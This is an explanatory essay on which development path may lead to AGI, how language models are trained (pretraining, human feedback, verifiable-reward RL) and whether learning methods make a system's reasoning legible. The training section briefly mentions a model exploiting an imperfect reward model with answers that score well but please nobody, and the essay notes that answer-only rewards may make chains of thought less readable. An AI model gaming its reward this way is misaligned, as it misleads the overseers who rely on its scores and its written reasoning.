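# Which path leads to artificial general intelligence, and whether the way a system learns decides how legible its thinking is

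## What is being asked, and how today's systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the cognitive work humans do across nearly all fields. People who forecast it disagree about whether developers will build it by scaling up today's language models, adding something those models lack, or turning to a different kind of learning system. Many of them also hold that how a system learns shapes how it will think, and therefore whether humans will be able to follow its thinking.

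That reasoning has three steps:

A. AGI will come from a particular development path, meaning a route with its own learning rule, training objective, data and architecture.

B. The way systems on that path learn limits how they can think.

People can already say something about how legible AGI's thinking will be, whether "legible" refers to its computation, concepts, written reasoning or behaviour.

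The conclusion depends on both premises, and the second must be fairly specific, because a learning method might limit a system's thinking without affecting whether a human can follow it.

One can also accept either premise without the other. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an April 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, says it is "not obvious" that systems like OpenAI's GPT models can scale to the hardest feats of science and engineering. But it argues that if they do, learning from human text will not have made their thinking human, because most ways of imitating people well involve a complex and alien process that happens to be good at imitation. It is just as coherent to feel sure that language models will become AGI and still think that training settles what a system can do but leaves open how it does it.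 *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, comes close to this position. It considers the likely architecture of human-level AGI more concrete than ever, though not certain, and leaves open whether such systems will share human abstractions.

Some arguments about machine thinking do not depend on the path to AGI. Genewein and colleagues relate N. Lawrence's argument that humans take in and give out information slowly, which forces them to compress the world into coarse abstractions. Digital systems have no such bottleneck and may form different abstractions, or fail to form them. If that is right, it applies to every digital AGI, however it learned. The DeepMind report's partial answer is that training on human data does seem to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree. That answer makes the path matter again,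 because not every path relies on human data.

### What would count as AGI

No definition of AGI is generally accepted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) attributes this partly to the fact that the companies building the models also write many of the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the term as a family of related thresholds, one of which is the ability to do human cognitive work in nearly all fields. Genewein and colleagues use a similar threshold, median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Two competing definitions set different thresholds.

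*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition from psychological testing, to divide intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. It then combines a system's results in these domains into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, with AGI at 100. A system that proves new theorems but cannot retain what it learned last week would not qualify as AGI.

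The other rival definition concerns learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, with human efficiency. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the argument behind this definition, which François Chollet, a co-founder of the prize, made in 2019. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can make a system skilled without giving it any general capacity to reason. The choice of definition affects which paths can reach AGI. A language model trained separately for every profession might in time satisfy a definition based on work done, but it would meet the ARC Prize definition only if it could also learn an unfamiliar job with about as much practice as a person needs.

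The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable than those that existed when most of these definitions were written. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September, reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. It also describes a proof, made with the model's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart; the previous bound was 240. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-made proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* for November show OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at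 97.72%. Performance is still uneven. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's measures of professional work.

Whether today's systems are already AGI depends largely on what one measures. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind called AGI close. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that this is a strange measure of intelligence,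 because labour markets and institutions determine what counts as valuable. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes two further quantities, generality and level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that AGI came with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first.

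People can agree on the ARC Prize result and still disagree about whether it shows AGI. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels, so it beat people on the foundation's own measure of efficient learning. Yet the foundation declined to call it AGI because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals. It was also unclear exactly what had been tested, because Astra's score depended on the harness (the software that connects a model to the game). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that the evidence to call it AGI was lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

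### Learning as the adjustment of numbers

All of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers, and it learns by adjusting them. Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021) starts with a simple template, y = a·x + b. Once the blanks a and b are filled in, the template becomes a model that predicts y from x, such as ice-cream sales from temperature. A neural network is a template with many more blanks, which researchers call weights or parameters. Its first layer takes a list of numbers and computes several weighted sums of them, each with different weights. It then passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and the results become the input of the next layer. Cotra's example network has ten weights, while the largest networks in regular use when she wrote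 had hundreds of billions.

Developers start with random weights and improve them by gradient descent, which works the same way for two weights as for billions. Suppose that a = 2 and b = 1, and that a training example pairs x = 3 with y = 10. The model predicts 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which is 3 too low. The goal is to reduce the squared error, which is (7 − 10)² = 9. By calculus, this error changes at a rate of 2 × (7 − 10) × 3 = −18 as a rises and 2 × (7 − 10) = −6 as b rises. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and raising a reduces it three times as fast. The list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly, in proportion to its rate and in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, a becomes 2.18 and b becomes 1.06. The model now predicts 7.6, and the squared error has fallen from 9 to 5.76. Training then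 repeats this process with the next example.

Fitting a straight line doesn't require this method, because a formula gives the best a and b directly. No such formula exists for a network, so taking small steps is the only practical way to find its weights. The procedure uses only the error and its slope. Developers choose what to score, but they don't choose the calculation that the weights end up performing. That calculation scores well but may or may not resemble anything a human would have designed, which is why the second premise needs an argument.

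### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given "She poured the tea into the", a model might assign 0.5 to "cup", 0.2 to "pot", 0.1 to "mug" and 0.2 to everything else together. If the training text continues with "mug", the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If the text continued with "cup" instead, the error would be about 0.69. In the "mug" case, a step of gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to make "mug" slightly more probable after similar text and the alternatives slightly less probable.

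*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as a sum over each training text, to make as large as possible:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens in order, and each term is the log-probability of a token given all the tokens before it. A model does best on this objective when its probabilities match how often writers continue a passage in each possible way. To produce text, the model draws one token according to its probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation.

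The task is simple to state, but some tokens are hard to predict. A model that can multiply will predict what follows "17 × 24 =" better than one that cannot, and knowing who committed the crime helps a model predict what follows the last clue in a detective story. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

### The stages of training

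In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, says a base model contains a great deal of knowledge but can do almost nothing with it on command, since it continues a question as readily as it answers one.

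Many developers now further train their models to predict selected mathematics, science and code, typically on 100 to 500 billion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this stage mid-training and says it is meant to instill habits that later stages can strengthen, such as checking a result, backtracking and splitting a problem into parts.

Next comes training on human feedback, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers, still by next-token prediction. This is imitation learning: the model gains a skill by reproducing what skilled agents have done. Then the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with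 the reward model. This last step is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. It usually maximises

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model)

where β sets the price of drifting away from the model that the fine-tuning produced. The penalty has a purpose: the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model free to move anywhere could find strange answers that score well and please nobody. With this method OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 gave answers that people preferred to those of much larger models without it. In commercial practice developers go round the loop many times, with fresh rankings and revised reward models.

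The last stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program replaces the reward model and checks whether, for example, a number is correct or code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose training ends this way. Every training task had an unambiguous automatic check, so its developers did not need a reward model, whose errors might have swamped the signal. They used a variant of a common method that compares a model's attempts with one another. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the simplest version, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward of 0.25, which gives +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. Gradient descent then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and the tokens of the failed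 ones less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Broke & Why* states the general rule that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, since Qwen already sometimes corrected its own mistakes and Llama did not. Two model families are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is consistent with a model learning nothing when all its attempts fail.

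The order of the stages can vary. Developers alternate between methods and tests, and for reasoning and agent work they often skip the human rankings. Outsiders must partly guess how closely the leading companies follow the sequence, because the companies publish little about it. In its announcement, for example, OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but does not give the training procedure.

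Before answering, a model trained with RLVR writes a chain of thought, which may run to many pages. The basic form of RLVR matters for the legibility of this working because the program checks only the answer. Any working that ends in a correct answer is rewarded, and every token in it gets the same credit, whether it belongs to a sound inference, a detour or a private abbreviation. In pretraining, by contrast, human-written text supplies the right next token at every position.

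## What a development path is, and what counts as an ingredient

Pretraining and RLVR adjust the same network by the same method, gradient descent, but they score different things and take their examples from different places. Four choices of this kind define a development path:

- the learning rule, meaning the procedure that changes the system, such as gradient descent
- the training objective, meaning the quantity that this procedure improves, such as accuracy at predicting text
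- the data, which might be human writing, video or the system's own attempts at a task
- the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation whose numbers the learning rule adjusts

In the magazine Asterisk, former DeepMind research scientist Adam Marblestone similarly lists architectures, learning rules and training signals as the key ingredients of modern AI. Data should count as a separate ingredient because changing it alone can change what a system learns. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of rival approaches, describes an example from 2022, when researchers trained an early GPT-style model on lists of moves in the board game Othello instead of on prose. The model still only predicted the next item in a sequence, but its internal activity came to represent the board, which nobody had shown it.

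An ingredient is a component that a given path needs to reach AGI, so a component can be an ingredient of one path and irrelevant to another. Language models, for example, need human writing because they are pretrained to predict it, while a system that learns chess by playing against itself does not need any.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely first

Someone who says that AGI "needs" an ingredient may mean that it is necessary, so no AGI could lack it. People also say that an ingredient is sufficient, meaning that enough computing power would turn it into AGI without further invention. A more modest claim is that the first AGI will contain the ingredient. This could be true even if the ingredient is neither necessary nor sufficient, if it is cheap or the leading companies have already built their tools around it. Premise A of the argument about legibility requires only the modest claim,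 because it is a forecast about what developers will build.

The human brain is generally intelligent, but it doesn't contain a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, or learn by reading the internet, so general intelligence requires neither. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, that AGI will very likely use neural networks because the brain is a generally intelligent neural network. The brain does show that some neural network is sufficient for general intelligence, but not that a network trained on text would be, or that neural networks are necessary.

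Proving necessity is much harder, because the proof has to cover every possible AGI. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, come close for one candidate. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. Their theorem concerns an agent that receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, then someone who sees only the agent's choices can recover P with an error of at most

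√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals 11 steps deep, and at most 0.075 for one that can handle 101 steps. To recover the probability, one offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, as one might offer a person a choice of bets. The agent's first move shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these choices give an estimate of the probability.

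The proof holds for any training method and architecture, but it assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent observes it completely, that its rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The result also depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can behave perfectly even though its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities.

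Even where the theorem applies, developers need not build in a world model, because training may produce one, as it seems to have done with Othello. The theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, so the agent may or may not contain a separate component that an engineer could point to. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and much else, and even a bare policy for choosing actions can be regarded as containing one. Depending on the meaning, "AGI needs a world model" may be close to a theorem or a disputed proposal about design.

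### The candidate paths

The table describes seven paths by the four choices. "Open" means that the path's advocates have not settled that choice, or that the path does not require them to.

| Path | Learning rule | Objective | Data | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled language models with RL | Gradient descent | Predict the next token, then earn reward | Human text, then the model's own attempts | Usually a transformer |
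| RL from scratch | Usually gradient descent | Earn reward | The system's own experience | Open |
| LeCun's world models | Gradient descent | Predict a summary of what comes next; keep a built-in cost low | Mostly video and other observation, some interaction | Six modules, including a world model and a planner |
| Marcus's hybrids | Gradient descent for the networks, otherwise open | Open | Examples, plus explicit stored knowledge | Networks joined to symbolic rules |
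| Brain-like AGI | Continual model-based RL | Predict what happens; earn built-in rewards | The system's own experience | A part that learns and a mostly fixed part that steers it |
| Whole brain emulation | Whatever the copied brain uses | Whatever the copied brain has | Scans of one brain | The wiring of that brain |
| Simulated evolution | Random variation and selection | Survive and reproduce | A simulated environment | Open |

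Scaled language models get most of their knowledge from human writing, and their weights normally stay fixed once training ends. This path therefore determines where a system's first concepts come from, but not how much later training by reward will change them.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, introduced the broader idea of "prosaic AGI" in 2016, meaning AGI that developers build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. A language model could qualify, but so could other systems, and Christiano thought at the time that developers would most likely use reinforcement learning to train a superhuman one. The transformer appeared a year later, but it can be seen as a better network design rather than a discovery about intelligence. Prosaic AGI has no row in the table because the term specifies only that the four choices will look familiar,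 not what they are.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants to build AI that learns without human examples. His 2017 system AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. According to the publication Transformer, he raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence this way. Its systems would have human concepts only if those concepts proved useful.

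*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to pursue world models at his own company, AMI. His design, set out in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), has separate modules for perception, memory, prediction, choosing actions, measuring cost and configuring the other modules for each task. One part of the cost module is hard-wired and computes immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the machine. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. To act, the system proposes sequences of actions, predicts their outcomes, and looks for the sequence with the lowest expected cost. It carries out the first action in that sequence and then plans again.

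The world model in this design learns by a method called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). JEPA takes two pieces of data, such as successive segments of a video, converts each into a list of numbers, and learns to predict the second list from the first. Since it doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore details such as the position of each leaf beside a road. With no other requirement, it could give every segment the same list, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. Training therefore also rewards lists that carry a lot of information about their segments. On LeCun's path, the design would fix where a system's basic drives are and how it plans, but training would determine the concepts in its world model.

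Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposes combining neural networks with the symbolic rules of older AI. His goal differs slightly from AGI. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he calls it "robust" intelligence, the ability to apply knowledge reliably and flexibly across a wide range of problems, as an ordinary adult can. He gives the example of a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from even numbers only, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network returns 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. A conventional program that outputs x will copy any number, since the variable x can stand for all of them.

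Marcus concludes that robust AI must have machinery for manipulating symbols. His main support is that nobody knows of another reliable way to handle abstract knowledge, which doesn't show that no other way exists. He also accepts that a neural network could in principle manipulate symbols itself, so the machinery, like a world model, might be necessary without being a separate part. If developers did keep it separate, people could read some of the system's knowledge directly as rules. How much would depend on how the work was divided between the rules and the network.

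Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a future system with the learning methods of the human brain, whether researchers copy those methods from neuroscience or reinvent them. According to Marblestone's account in Asterisk, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts out producing little of use and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

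People feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of an admired colleague, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of such a person. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain contains circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from the thoughts in the learning subsystem. These predictions allow learned concepts to trigger innate responses. A system built this way would keep learning throughout its life, and its designers would choose its innate rewards but not which concepts those rewards became attached to.

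Marblestone notes that Byrnes's picture overlaps substantially with LeCun's. The hard-wired cost in LeCun's architecture has much the same function as Byrnes's steering subsystem, and its critic module resembles a Thought Assessor. The two could count as separate paths or as versions of one path, depending on how finely one describes an architecture.

Whole brain emulation would scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. It would determine more about the resulting system than any other path. If it worked, the system would think as that person does, although its builders might not understand how. Simulated evolution would determine the least, because its builders would know in advance only that the resulting minds had done well in their environment. Natural evolution has produced general intelligence, so variation and selection can suffice, but repeating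 the process could take an enormous amount of computing.

### Is the transformer an ingredient or a convenience?

A transformer relates the parts of a text to one another through attention. For each token, the network compares that token with all the earlier ones, turns the similarities into weights, and takes a weighted sum of information from the earlier tokens. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention avoids this quadratic growth by keeping a fixed-size running summary, which the network updates at each token. LSTMs, an older type of network, also keep such a summary.

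Developers can replace much of a transformer's full attention with linear attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes hybrids in which a chosen number of layers keep full attention, so that the model can still retrieve details from far back in a text, and the rest use linear attention. Replacing all of the full attention may limit what a model can do. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) analyses tasks in which a network must apply one function after another, such as finding a person's employer, then the employer's city, then the city's mayor. On these tasks, linear layers are a poor substitute for full-attention layers, because even exponentially many of them add only marginally to what the network can do. However, a model that writes down each intermediate answer may not need to complete the whole chain in one pass,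 so this result does not establish that AGI requires full attention.

The practical case for the transformer is that it needs less computation than the alternatives. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs at predicting text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the gap keeps growing with scale, the transformer goes from being a convenience at small scale to being close to an ingredient at large scale, because nobody would have enough computation to use LSTMs instead. The transformer is therefore not necessary for AGI in general, but some amount of full attention may be an ingredient of the language-model path, given the computation developers are likely to have.

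### Was RLVR a new path?

RLVR kept the learning rule and architecture of earlier language models but changed the objective and the data, so counting changes does not settle whether it was a new path. A more useful question is whether RLVR would work without pretraining. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program, so RLVR would have almost nothing to reinforce. The OctoThinker experiment also suggested that RLVR depends on earlier training. Transformer credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, but says models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining.

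On this evidence, RLVR is a stage of the language-model path. AlphaZero could learn without pretraining because even random self-play produces some wins to learn from. If developers found a way for an untrained system to succeed at general work often enough to learn from it, they could drop pretraining, and the result would belong to Silver's path instead.

### Where does the system end?

Marcus believes the hybrid path has already begun. His April 2026 post, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, discusses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which consists of a language model and the software that runs it. He points to a leak of that software's source code, which revealed a 3,167-line component built largely from if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He counts Claude Code as "neurosymbolic", a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI, but calls this only a starting point.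 His 2020 programme also required large-scale knowledge, reasoning and explicit models of the world.

The classification depends on what one counts as the system. The model inside Claude Code learned as other language models do, and the same four choices describe it. Only the larger system, which includes the software around the model, has a hybrid architecture. It makes sense to include the software when judging capability, because it can matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's scores with two different harnesses showed. The model and the software need separate treatment when judging legibility, because a programmer can read the software's if-then rules, but those rules don't explain the calculation inside the model.

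### What if language models invent their successor?

Marblestone told Transformer that even if scaled-up language models never learn continually themselves, one "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher", though he does not expect this soon. Suppose one did, and the system it built learned by something like Byrnes's brain-like method.

A path describes how a system itself learns, so a brain-like AGI designed by language models would still be a brain-like AGI, just as it would be if neuroscientists had designed it. Yet someone who had predicted that scaling language models would lead to AGI could also fairly claim to have been right, because "language models will get us to AGI" can mean that they will become AGI or that they will build it. The difference matters more for legibility than for timing. Evidence that people can follow a language model's reasoning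 would not automatically apply to a successor that learned differently. It might apply in part if the successor trained on text that language models had written, because its training data would then be partly a product of the old path.

### "New paradigm" as a matter of degree

Critics of language models often say that AGI requires a new paradigm. Alexander asks how new it would have to be. He lists the landmarks that led to today's systems:

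- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer and the language model in 2017
- training on human feedback, and chatbots, in 2022
- chain of thought in 2024

He treats these as branching points on an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent common ancestor, while other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron are only distantly related to them. One can then ask where any proposed path to AGI would leave the branch that led to language models.

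According to Alexander, LeCun's path would move away from language models but stay within deep learning, while Marcus's would combine deep learning with something else. Both would be new paradigms, but they would inherit a good deal from existing systems. Alexander therefore argues that AGI would not necessarily be far off even if it needed a new paradigm.

The tree is an imperfect picture of how AI develops, because methods merge as well as branch. Marcus's hybrids would combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which has a separate history. Reinforcement learning also developed separately before it became part of language-model training, and Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of its algorithms in the 1980s. Some landmarks also group choices that developers can make separately. The 2017 entry includes both an architecture, the transformer, and a kind of model, but a developer could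 keep the architecture without that kind of model by training a transformer on LeCun's objective.

Closeness on the tree is also a poor guide to how similarly two systems think. Replacing most of a model's attention layers would change a design that dates from 2017, but might barely change the model's written reasoning. Training that rewards correct answers is much more recent, and it acts directly on that reasoning.

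## Whether today's ingredients are enough

Scaled language models with reinforcement learning have the strongest results so far, so premise A depends largely on whether that path already has every ingredient it needs. If it does, more computing power, more data and ordinary engineering will be enough to reach AGI. Otherwise, somebody must first have an idea about as new as the transformer was in 2017, and the resulting system may learn quite differently from today's.

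### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The argument that today's ingredients are enough began with the history of AI research. In the 1970s, according to Transformer, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton concluded from decades of such work that general methods that use a great deal of computation usually beat attempts to build human ways of thinking into a machine.

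A year later Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave the idea a quantitative form, as Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, recounts. They found that a language model's error at predicting text follows a power law. For computing power C, this means

error ≈ (k / C)^α

where k and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Eight such increases in a row reduce it to about 40% of where it started. The gains are small, but they are regular enough to plan around. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final performance from training runs that used up to 10,000 times less computing power.

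The scaling hypothesis goes further. Bakshi defines it as the claim that larger models, more data and more computing power, perhaps with refinements to the architecture, will yield systems approaching general intelligence. The power law doesn't establish this, because it describes error at predicting text, and nobody has a formula for predicting from that error whether a system could run a laboratory. Sutton's lesson isn't specific to language models either. David Silver, who studied under Sutton, is pursuing a different general method, trial and error without human examples.

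### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, after discovering that the zeta function now named after him governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

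Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean community certified both the proof and the statement of the theorem the next day, according to its announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The statement needed its own check because a proof checker confirms only that the steps prove the theorem as written, and someone could have written the Riemann hypothesis incorrectly. The community ran several checkers by different programmers, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

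A mathematician took part, so the model did not produce the proof unaided. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that the model did much of the decisive work but doesn't show who chose the approach. Mathematics also suits RLVR unusually well, because a program can immediately check whether a proof is correct. A path to AGI could therefore produce systems that excel at mathematics but lack something needed for work that is harder to check.

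The proof counts heavily against one sceptical view. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, compared a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has holes. He told Transformer that a model with fixed weights cannot produce truly new ideas on its own. Yet in its announcement, the Lean community looks forward to mathematicians explaining "the new ideas in this proof". Cao could reply that a person was involved. He could also reply that the proof only recombines existing mathematics, but by that standard few human proofs would contain new ideas either.

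### Is progress speeding up?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, where a task's length is the time a human programmer needs for it. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates for a series of models:

| Model | Released | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
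| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling a little more often than every five months.

In the autumn of 2026 METR also investigated whether AI was speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

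The estimate relies on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

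METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the scaling hypothesis, in which progress comes almost entirely from computing power. But it is encouraging for the language-model path as a whole, because models on that path seem to be helping researchers find better methods.

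Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence it found most informative.

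Even a large acceleration on this index would not show that the path has everything it needs, because the index covers tasks with clear answers. Scores on such tasks could keep rising while models still lacked something that open-ended work requires. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models, warned that the skills involved in AI research were becoming harder to measure.

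### Can models decide what to try?

Besides being able to write code and run experiments, researchers need "research taste", the judgement to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two. The model under test, the Researcher, could only describe experiments. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. The Researcher then proposed the next experiment, and this cycle repeated until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

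The eight tasks were new and open-ended, and included selecting pretraining data and protecting a model against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models, usually six times on each task. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

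However, the models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. So models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, while their ability to go beyond it has improved more steadily.

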